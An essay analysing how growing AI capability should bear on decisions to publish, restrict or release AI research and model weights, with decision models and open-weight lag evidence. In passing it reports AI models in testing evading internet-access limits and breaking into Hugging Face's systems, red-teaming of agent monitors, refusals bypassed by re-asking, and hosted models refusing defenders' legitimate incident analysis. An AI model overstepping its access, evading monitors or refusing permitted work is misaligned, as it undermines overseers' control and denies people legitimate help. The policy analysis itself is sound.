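# How capability progress should bear on decisions to publish or restrict AI research

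## What is decided when AI research is published or restricted?

Publication norms in artificial intelligence (AI) are the customs and rules that guide what researchers and companies share about their systems, with whom, and when. The legal scholar Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, credits early leaders of machine learning with deliberately creating a custom of openness so that others could check each advance and the whole field could use it. This custom has weakened for the most capable systems. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, examined releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that large firms increasingly kept their strongest models closed after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, while smaller models stayed mostly open.

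AI researchers have not settled on a new rule for deciding what to publish. At meetings on the subject held by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together, some researchers thought the consequences of their work lay outside their job, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do, according to its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Biology and computer security began addressing the problem earlier. Whittlestone and Ovadya's *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* points out that specialist bodies in biology classify microorganisms by risk, and that security researchers have procedures for reporting a software flaw before they announce it.

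### Five things a developer can share

A developer deciding whether to make "a model" or "the research" open has at least five different things to share, and can share one without the others.

Methods are the algorithms and training recipes set out in the technical paper, the code and the configuration settings. Publishing them lets readers reproduce the work or improve on it. Solaiman observes that developers withhold them for competitive reasons as well as for fear of misuse. Publishing a method cannot be undone, because people who understand it can keep using it, including on systems its inventors never considered.

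Capability measurements consist of test scores, the results of trials with human users, and the transcripts behind them. They let customers, regulators and other researchers judge what a system can do and prepare for it. A score alone gives little help to someone who wants to copy or misuse the model, but transcripts give more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) weighs the value of transcripts for catching faulty test methods against the chance that they reveal details about particular pathogens or weak points in a model's safeguards. A developer can correct a published result but can't take back information that people have already read.

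Safety findings concern how systems fail and which protections hold. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first assessment of its kind. Other developers with similar monitors can learn from such a finding where to look for flaws, and so can anyone trying to evade those monitors. Disclosure cannot be reversed, but the danger may pass once the developer has repaired the flaw, because the description then mostly helps people who build defences.

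Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is the least reversible of the five steps because it gives others the capability itself and not just a description of it. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model in private, keep the same version for years and retrain it without asking permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, warns that risks spread "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released" and that users can remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily.

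Downloading a model does not by itself give someone a usable system. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines, even at reduced numerical precision, takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Renting machines lowers the upfront cost, and smaller models trained to imitate a large one can run on a personal computer. Hardware costs may keep some people from using a released model for a while, but that barrier can fall without any further decision by the developer.

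Use through a service is the last of the five. The model stays on the developer's computers, and users send requests and receive answers. This meets most users' needs, but researchers get less because they cannot examine the model's internals, and everyone's requests pass through the provider. The developer can suspend an account, remove a function or close the service, but this only stops future use. Users keep the answers they have already received, and a competitor with enough answers can train an imitation, a practice known as distillation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists distillation alongside theft and rival releases as a way around restriction.

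### Information hazards and dual use

Much of the vocabulary for these decisions comes from the philosopher Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom leaves aside the harm that false information can do.

Nick Bostrom's "Information Hazards" distinguishes several ways information can cause harm. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. With an idea hazard, the general idea may be enough for a well-prepared engineer, and sometimes showing that something is possible encourages others to attempt it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to facts that are already public, because an adversary with countless options then knows where to look. Model weights fit the description of a data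 hazard well, and a published training method can be an idea hazard even with most of its details missing. A capability score can create an attention hazard although it contains no instructions. Secrecy can also be hazardous, since a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may convince an adversary that it is worth having.

Bostrom catalogues these harms but says he does not try to settle how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Labelling a result an information hazard is a reason to weigh whether to publish it, but does not by itself justify withholding it.

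"Dual use" describes research or technology that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Almost everything fits that description, so governments have defined narrower categories. The 2012 United States policy, which ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* cites, covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected to produce something that could be directly misused to pose a significant threat. What falls into this category depends on what is understood at the time, and the American rules are still changing. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 version. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a policy that continues to allow funding for biology that uses AI, while a new interagency group monitors the overlap between the two fields.

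*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that AI is dual use in two ways. People can use a system directly for good or bad ends, and they can also rebuild a system designed only for good ends so that it serves bad ones. This makes selective disclosure difficult. A government can reveal one fact and withhold another, but Shevlane thinks no amount of disclosed know-how lets users achieve only the good ends. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. The researchers released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for that code online had the full system, and the others could not get any text from it.

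### Between full publication and secrecy

However, withholding information is only one way to restrict research. Shevlane proposes an alternative called structured access, in which the developer lets people use the tool but keeps the information needed to recreate it. A developer has roughly these choices between silence and full publication.

| Option | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still decide |
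|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nothing, perhaps not even news that the work exists | Everything, unless the work leaks |
| Redaction | A paper or report without its most sensitive details | Whether to add the details later |
| Delay | Notice now, the material at a later date or once a condition holds | Whether the condition has arrived |
| Selected recipients | Early or fuller material for vetted people | Whom to include next, but not what recipients pass on |
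| Structured access | Use of a model through a service with rules | Who may use it, for what, and for how long |
| Staged release | Weaker versions or smaller audiences first, then more | Whether to take the next step |
| Open weights | Parameters to download, run and modify | Whether to add training data and code |
| Full publication | Weights, code, data and documentation | Nothing about the material already out |

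A developer can combine these options. It might give a model to security teams first, so that they can fix weaknesses before wider release (a defender-first window), then offer it as a service, then publish the weights. Each arrangement depends on the developer's ability to prevent leaks of what it has not yet released. In 2022, Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked after twelve days.

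Different parts of the same research can be released to different degrees. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes separating openness about evidence from openness about capability, and draws an analogy to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not their manufacturing routes. A laboratory could likewise withhold a model's weights but publish a full account of how the model performed in tests.

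### Why capability matters to the choice

The benefits and harms of releasing an AI system depend on what the system can do. In 2019, OpenAI said it was worried that people could use GPT-2 to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam or abuse. Charnock and colleagues recount that in 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally got around their limits on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There is no obvious reason why a publication policy designed for systems like GPT-2 should apply to models with these capabilities.

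It is tempting to conclude that the more capable a system is, the more secret it should be. To see why this does not follow, it helps to separate the quantities that progress can change. Crootof lists ten considerations for a release decision, among them the likelihood and magnitude of harm and the opportunity cost of not publishing. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace disagreement about openness partly to beliefs about how harmful misuse would be and how harmful reduced openness would be, and partly to beliefs about whether restriction prevents much misuse in practice. Put together, these give four quantities: the probability *p* that release leads to serious harm, the size *H* of that harm, the benefit *B* that restriction forgoes, and the effectiveness *e* of restriction, meaning the share of the expected harm that it would actually prevent. On a crude accounting, restriction is worth its cost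 when

*e* × *p* × *H* > *B*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the harm is 1,000 units, its probability is 1%, restriction is 80% effective and the forgone benefit is 5 units. Restriction then prevents 8 units of expected harm and forgoes 5 units of benefit, so the developer should restrict. Now suppose that a year of progress doubles the probability of harm to 2%, but that other groups have meanwhile released comparable models, which reduces effectiveness to 20%. Restriction now prevents only 4 units of expected harm and still forgoes 5 units of benefit, so the developer should no longer restrict, even though the model is twice as dangerous. If nobody else had caught up, restriction would prevent 16 units and would still be justified if the forgone benefit doubled.

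The four quantities do not necessarily move together. A stronger model may raise the probability of harm by lowering the skill that an attacker needs, and the size of the harm by opening up targets that were out of reach. It is also more useful to people who repair software or look for medicines, so they lose more if it is restricted. Restriction becomes less effective as rivals publish substitutes, which also reduce the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. But if the newest models need more computing power than most people can get, restriction may remain effective for longer than it did with small models.

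The argument that more capable systems call for more secrecy needs at least two further premises: that the expected harm grows faster than the forgone benefit, and that restriction still prevents a good part of that harm. The opposite argument, that powerful systems should be open because so much good depends on them, needs similar premises about benefits and the futility of restriction. Commey's mathematical model of release gives reason for caution about both arguments. It compares controlled access, a defender-first window and two versions of open weights, and each of the four comes out best under some assumptions. How often each one does so depends heavily on the ranges Commey allows for the inputs, so a laboratory cannot use the model to decide what to do until someone has estimated those inputs.

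The inequality also leaves out time. A developer can release withheld weights later but cannot recall published ones. Commey adds a separate penalty for irreversible losses. Crootof grants that this asymmetry favours caution, but warns that a strict precautionary rule would paralyse useful work, since nobody can show that a release will have no bad consequences. Withholding is not fully reversible either, because a laboratory that publishes late cannot give defenders back the months they went without the tool.

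### Imperfect evidence, interested judges

Whoever estimates the four quantities will rely on capability evidence, meaning any observation that bears on what an AI system can do, whether from a test, a trial with human users, an incident or real-world output. This evidence is weakest where the stakes are highest. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability. A test can show that a system has a dangerous ability, but if it finds none, the testers may just not have found the right prompt or tool to bring it out.

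Developers who stand to gain or lose from the answer hold most of this evidence. A company can exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that it wanted for commercial reasons, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. Even a company acting in good faith can have mixed motives. Shevlane notes that OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only as a service, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern about mass-produced disinformation. Commercial interests can equally favour release. In Commey's model, a private laboratory weighs its profit against only the share of the harm that it would bear itself, whereas society bears all of it. The laboratory and society can therefore disagree about a release even when they agree completely about what the AI model can do.

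## Does withholding delay the people it is meant to delay?

Restriction prevents harm only if the people who would misuse a piece of research cannot soon get it, or something equally useful, from somewhere else. It also does harm if it delays people who would have used the research for protection. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the factors that decide which effect is larger. They consider only security, meaning whether publication makes deliberate misuse more or less harmful, and leave out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a paper that makes misuse somewhat worse might still be worth publishing.

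### What helps attackers and what helps defenders

How much withholding research delays attackers depends largely on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. If attackers would not otherwise get the knowledge, it matters whether they would read the research and could use it. Some attackers pay no attention to research. Some papers contain everything needed to do harm, while others supply one part of a project that also takes money and expertise. Attackers can also misuse defensive knowledge, for instance by studying the design of a detection system to learn how to evade it.

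The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the work but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it varies between parts of the same work. A scientific insight helps capable groups that had narrowly missed it. Code is most useful to less capable groups, because capable ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights are most useful to people who cannot pay to train a model, so a developer that publishes the paper but withholds the weights mostly delays those people.

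Defenders' gains also depend on whether they already had the knowledge and can apply it. But for defenders, it also matters how many more people would start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

These last factors explain why people who study software security usually favour disclosure. A vendor can often fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. OpenAI borrowed the field's language when it called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and critics who thought OpenAI should have published everything at once borrowed it too.

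Shevlane and Dafoe warn against borrowing the conclusion along with the language, because the same factors lead to different answers in other fields. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every building that used them. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is a more extreme case, since it helps a country build a nuclear bomb but doesn't help its neighbours protect themselves from one.

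Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI misuse exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can change. Automatic detection has limits. With Grover, a model built to generate fake news articles, once a detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch. Detecting cloned voices might also require surveillance of ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

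Their examples come from a time when the main worry was synthetic text and speech. AI models can now find and exploit software flaws, which vendors can patch, so the comparison with software disclosure fits these models better than it fit the models of 2020. It is still imperfect, because disclosing a flaw tells attackers about only that flaw, whereas releasing a model helps them look for flaws in any program, including programs that nobody maintains.

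Researchers often defend publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave this argument out. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, since otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. This makes sense for setting a norm, but it is less helpful for predicting the effect of one laboratory's decision. Once a rival has released a comparable model, withholding no longer delays anyone who can use that model.

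### Harm compared with what was already possible

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, build this comparison into a method for assessing marginal risk. An analyst first identifies a particular threat and the people behind it, how much of that harm already happens without open models, and what defences exist against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, asks how easily new defences could deal with any increase, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They thought these studies, though not necessarily wrong, did not show on their own that open models had made things worse.

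Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, one of which was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had used automated tools for this long before language models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Defenders could run the same tools and had better access to their own systems. The researchers therefore judged the marginal risk to be low.

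The other case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to produce such images with editing software, but now they could adapt an open image model to a particular person, and once someone shared the adapted model, others could use it without any expertise. Many of these models ran on a laptop or even a phone. Here Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. Both cases concern open weights, so we cannot judge the size of the risk from the release format alone.

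The low estimate for vulnerability search was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions need to be rechecked as models improve. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their method cannot settle a release decision, because it does not weigh the risk against the benefits of release or cover unforeseen dangers.

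If analysts compare each new model with the models already available, every release can also look harmless while the total possible harm keeps growing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. In a hypothetical example, if each of ten releases added 5% to the harm that was possible just before it, the possible harm after the tenth would be about 63% higher than at the start.

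### A race between adversaries and defenders

A comparison with existing tools can show that a substitute is available without showing who has it. Commey's mathematical model deals with this by giving different groups different waiting times. In the model, a laboratory already has a dual-use AI system and is deciding how to release it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can pursue substitutes even if the laboratory restricts access. Defenders are spread across many organisations, often with few resources. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money and mostly use whatever is easy to get.

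Commey assumes that each of the first two groups obtains an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant chance of success per unit of time. This chance is called the acquisition rate, and the average wait is one divided by it. In the baseline case, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years. A group's rate is the sum of the rates for all the routes open to it, including theft, distillation, its own research, access bought through an intermediary and a rival's release. A well-funded group has more routes, so it tends to have a higher rate.

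To see whom restriction delays more, we can add up the time that each group has the capability, counting later years for less. If *s* is the adversaries' rate and *r* is the discount rate, their expected discounted time with a substitute is

*s* / (*r* × (*s* + *r*)).

The same formula applies to defenders, with their own rate in place of *s*. Commey sets *r* at 0.35, so someone with immediate and permanent access would have 1/0.35, or about 2.86, discounted years of access. Under restriction, adversaries have about 2.09 and defenders about 1.90. Restriction therefore delays both groups, but it delays defenders more, taking 0.95 discounted years from them and 0.77 from adversaries.

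The formula always gives more time to the group with the higher rate, so restriction gives an access advantage to whichever group finds substitutes faster, adversaries or defenders. In Commey's example, the rate is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders. After a year of restriction, about 82% of adversaries would still lack a substitute but only 22% of defenders would, so immediate release would have added 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders.

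Even if adversaries have an access advantage under restriction, the laboratory should not necessarily release the capability. It may be much more useful for attack than for defence, so adversaries can gain more from release even though fewer of them were waiting for it. The comparison also mostly leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have almost no way to obtain a substitute under restriction and would get nearly the whole capability at once from release.

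### When broad release beats control

Commey next asks how fast adversaries must be before releasing the weights is better than keeping control. Suppose, in a simple version with invented numbers, that harm rises in proportion to capability and that sophisticated adversaries would do 100 units of discounted harm if they had the capability from the first day. Suppose also that the other effects of release add up to a net gain of 40 units, which is the help to defenders and the wider benefits minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses.

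If adversaries could never find a substitute, release would add 100 units of harm for a gain of 40, and the laboratory should keep control. If they could find one immediately, release would bring the gain of 40 without adding to what they can do. With Commey's discount rate, the two policies are equally good at an acquisition rate of 0.525 a year, which is an average wait of about 1.9 years, and release is better if adversaries are faster than this. If the gain were only 20 units, release would be better only if the average wait were under nine months.

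The threshold may not exist. If opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses outweigh all the benefits of release, so that the other effects total minus 10 units, control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries catch up. Even if they already had a substitute, release would still do net harm through other people. If the other effects were instead worth 120 units, release would be better even if adversaries had no other route. Showing that adversaries will soon catch up therefore settles the question only when the other effects are positive but smaller than the harm those adversaries could do.

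### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window is an attempt to avoid this choice. It creates a real head start only if the selected defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey calculates the probability of this as

*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*)),

where *m* is the rate at which the selected defenders deploy protections, *s* is the adversaries' substitution rate, *t* is the length of the window in years and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries if both have unlimited time. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

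If *m* = 4, *s* = 2 and *t* = 0.5, defenders need three months on average, adversaries need six, and the window lasts six months. The fraction is 4/6, or 0.67, and the bracket is 0.95, so the window's probability of success is about 0.63. Doubling the window's length would raise this only to about 0.67, while doubling the defenders' speed would raise it to about 0.79.

If instead *m* = 0.5, *s* = 4 and *t* = 1, the window is twice as long, but defenders need two years on average and adversaries only three months. The probability falls to about 0.11 and would stay there even if the window never ended, because adversaries usually finish first. A year's delay therefore protects hardly anyone in this case. It may still benefit the laboratory, since Commey notes that controlled access protects revenue whether or not it improves security.

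The formula favors the policy in some ways, because it treats defenders as one representative group, assumes that their protections work and ignores leaks from the selected recipients. It can also understate the policy's value, because a window may have benefits other than an exclusive head start.

Z.AI, a Chinese developer, has tried a sequence of this kind. According to the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI co-wrote, vetted security partners evaluated its GLM-5.3 model first, other users then got access through a service, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Evaluating a model does not by itself protect anybody, so we would need to know what the partners had fixed by the time the weights came out to tell whether this was a head start in Commey's sense.

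### How far the answer depends on the inputs

The full model adds up these effects for controlled access, a defender-first window, safeguarded open weights and minimally restricted open weights. The defender-first window ends in open release after a chosen delay of up to two years. Safeguarded open weights come with refusals and other default protections, which sophisticated users can remove. Minimally restricted open weights lack most of these protections.

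At the baseline settings, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation, since it is close to the imposed maximum. Commey then ran the model at 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights were the best policy at 43.6% of these points, followed by the defender-first window at 31.3%, controlled access at 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions at 6.8%.

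These figures show how much of a chosen range of assumptions favours each policy, so 43.6% is not the probability that safeguarded release is right. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate competing mechanisms and did not estimate them from data. Controlled access won at only 7.7% of points with narrower ranges and at 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights won at 33.4%. A defender of either policy could get a more favourable figure by adjusting the bounds.

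The table shows which inputs change the result. For each input, it lists how often controlled access came out best in the lowest and highest quarters of that input's range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' substitution speed | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse after open release | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Possible one-off losses under control, such as a compromised provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |

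Faster adversaries weaken the case for control, as the simpler calculation suggested. But over these ranges, the amount of opportunistic misuse matters about three times as much as adversaries' speed, and the size of the wider benefits about twice as much. An argument about openness based only on whether foreign governments will catch up therefore omits the inputs that changed Commey's results most. Defenders' productivity also matters. Safeguarded open weights won at 26.8% of points where wider participation added little to defence and at 60.4% where it added a lot.

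The ranking also depends on the wider benefits of the three policies that end in open weights, and the scan varied these benefits only slightly. Commey assumed a fixed order, with minimally restricted weights the most beneficial, and scaled all three up or down together. Someone who doubts that order cannot learn much from the percentages.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best evidence on how quickly substitutes appear comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

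The two ends of the newer range come from different kinds of test. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill. AISI also tested models on simulated computer networks, where they must plan and carry out a long attack without help, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the models, so it probably underestimated the open ones slightly.

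Broader measures give a similar figure. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (September 2026) reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated an overall gap of 4.4 months, close to the four months estimated by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy, but the figure is hard to dismiss on those grounds because Epoch's estimate and AISI's cyber results are similar.

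The lag varies widely between tasks, which a single figure does not show. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came out shortly after AISI's comparison. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated corporate network, however, Kimi K3 completed the entire attack once in ten attempts.

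This is why an "adequate substitute" has to be adequate for a particular purpose. The security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Anthropic's coding agent at detecting one common type of access-control flaw. But Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Anthropic's Mythos at producing working attacks. GLM-5.2 may already be an adequate substitute for people checking their own code for that type of flaw, but people who want to break into well-protected systems don't have one.

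The Decoder suggests an explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results. An American official has accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so those outputs would contain few examples of it. If this is right, restrictions on a hosted service can delay substitutes for the dangerous skill much more than substitutes for the other skills. But this is conjecture, and Moonshot may have put less work into cyber skills.

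### Why a release lag is not an acquisition time

If AISI's figure could be used directly in Commey's formula, an average wait of four to seven months would mean an adversary rate of 1.7 to 3 a year, well above the baseline of 0.95. With Commey's baseline speed for defenders, the chance that a six-month window succeeds would fall from about 60% to between 43% and 52%.

But the lag measures the time between two release dates, and an adversary's wait can be shorter or longer. A group waits less if it steals the weights or buys access through an intermediary before any open model catches up, and more if it cannot run the open model when it arrives. The lag is also estimated from past models, and AISI says that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. According to SC Media, Anthropic expected many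 other companies to develop Mythos-class models within six to twelve months.

The release lag alone cannot show that restriction favours adversaries, because an open release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. If both groups relied entirely on open releases and could use them equally quickly, they would get their substitutes at the same time and restriction would give neither an advantage. Any advantage has to come from other differences, such as theft, money or skill, which the lag does not measure. Commey's model also does not cover open releases that supply both groups at once, because it assumes that each group obtains its substitute independently.

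The hardware a model needs can limit who is able to use it after its weights are published. The Chinese company DeepSeek announced its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published the weights the same day, together with six smaller models trained to imitate it. People without a large computing cluster could start with one of the smaller models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, offered it as a service immediately and published the weights eleven days later. Those weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 AI processors, so a small hospital can download Kimi K3 but is unlikely to be able to run it.

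Even defenders who were paying attention had little time to prepare for the release of Kimi K3's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared at most eleven days before the release, which was due by 27 July. Defenders also had no head start during the delay, because Moonshot was already offering the model as a service that both they and attackers could use from the first day.

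The lag also depends on hardware. Tom's Hardware notes that the four-month figure compares models running on their providers' machines. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. For an organisation with one machine of its own, the gap is much wider than four months. Commey therefore recommends recording when each group can use a model as well as when the model's weights come out, and reviewing a release decision if costs fall sharply or new foreign weights appear.

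Defenders who have access to a model can also have their requests blocked. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's response team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the services blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, examining more than 17,000 recorded events without sending any of the material to an outside provider.

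In this case, restrictions meant for attackers delayed defenders during an emergency, and an open-weight model solved the problem. But this is one case, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long the delays last. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model ready on their own machines for work that hosted services reject.

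### Misuse that restriction can still prevent

If a hostile government already has an adequate substitute, restricting one more model does not hinder that government and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The case for restriction then depends on the risk that others might misuse the model, and on losses that nobody could reverse after release.

People with little skill are a large part of this case. Another open model may greatly help someone who could not previously mount an attack, even if it adds little for a capable adversary. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly advise researchers to consider all wrongdoers, not just the most capable. The marginal risk from non-consensual imagery came mostly from people with little skill. Falling prices may also help such people mount cyber attacks. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models,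 $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Default safeguards might reduce opportunistic misuse even after open release, because an opportunist may give up at the first refusal, although a professional can remove the safeguards. Commey shows that releasing weights with safeguards is better than releasing them without when the harm from the misuse that the safeguards deter outweighs the trouble they cause legitimate users. In the baseline case, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defensive usefulness by 13%, and safeguarded release is much better.

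The policy that did best in Commey's scan, safeguarded open weights, assumes that safeguards deter at least 30% of opportunistic misuse. Nobody has shown that today's safeguards do this for cyber attacks, and recent tests give reason to doubt it. AISI got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek's V4-Pro by asking again a few times, which requires no skill. Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber work without resisting. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but it also helped to develop cyber attacks. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

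The distinction between experts and casual users may also fade after release. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and argue that the interaction between these tiers matters more than any one of them. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the result, after which an ordinary user only has to download it. The safeguards may then deter casual users only until somebody publishes an altered copy. Hosting sites can take down such copies, and Kapoor and colleagues thought this feasible for models built to produce sexual images, but people can still share copies directly.

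Irreversibility is more serious because developers cannot repair a bad release. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the old one have no reason to switch.

Some protections may survive open release. Tse and colleagues report recent studies in which developers removed hazardous material from the data before training. The resulting models resisted later attempts to restore the dangerous knowledge far better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. By contrast, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has reversed the effects of some methods for making a trained model forget.

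Filtering still has limits, because a user can give the model the missing information while using it. It also seems better suited to preventing biological attacks than cyber attacks. A developer can leave out details about making pathogens without making the model much less useful to most people. Doing the same for cyber attacks would be harder, because people who repair software need much of the same knowledge as people who attack it.

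## Which capability results should change a decision?

On the crude accounting given earlier, a developer should restrict a release when the harm that restriction is expected to avert, *e* × *p* × *H*, exceeds the benefit it forgoes, *B*. Dividing both sides by *e* × *H* gives the probability of serious harm above which the developer should restrict:

*p* > *B* / (*e* × *H*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* is 1, *H* is 20 and *e* is 0.5. The threshold is then 10%. A developer who puts the probability at 4% should release, and evidence that raises it to 9% should not change that decision, even if the evidence is very surprising.

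### How strong a result has to be

How far a result should move *p* depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if release would enable serious harm, divided by its probability if release would not. If 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would pass a test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 4% means odds of 4 to 96. A result with a ratio of 3 changes these to 12 to 96, or about 11%, which is above the threshold, so the developer should restrict. A result with a ratio of 1.5 gives odds of 6 to 96, or about 6%, so the developer should still release. This developer should restrict if the ratio is above about 2.7.

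The table adds some other invented cases, all with the same 10% threshold.

| Probability before | Likelihood ratio | Probability after | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5 | 5.9% | None, still release |
| 4% | 3 | 11.1% | Changes from release to restrict |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2.0% | None, still release |
| 30% | 3 | 56.3% | None, still restrict |
| 15% | 0.5 | 8.1% | Changes from restrict to release |

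A ratio of 20 is very strong evidence, but it doesn't change the decision of a developer who had good reason to start at 0.1%. The much weaker result in the last row does change a decision, because that developer started close to the threshold.

An impressive result can also have a ratio close to 1. If almost every new model sets a record in mathematics, whether or not it could help someone make a weapon, another record barely changes *p*. Three independent results with a ratio of 1.5 each would together raise *p* from 4% to about 12%, enough to change the decision. But if the three tests measure much the same ability, the second and third results add little evidence.

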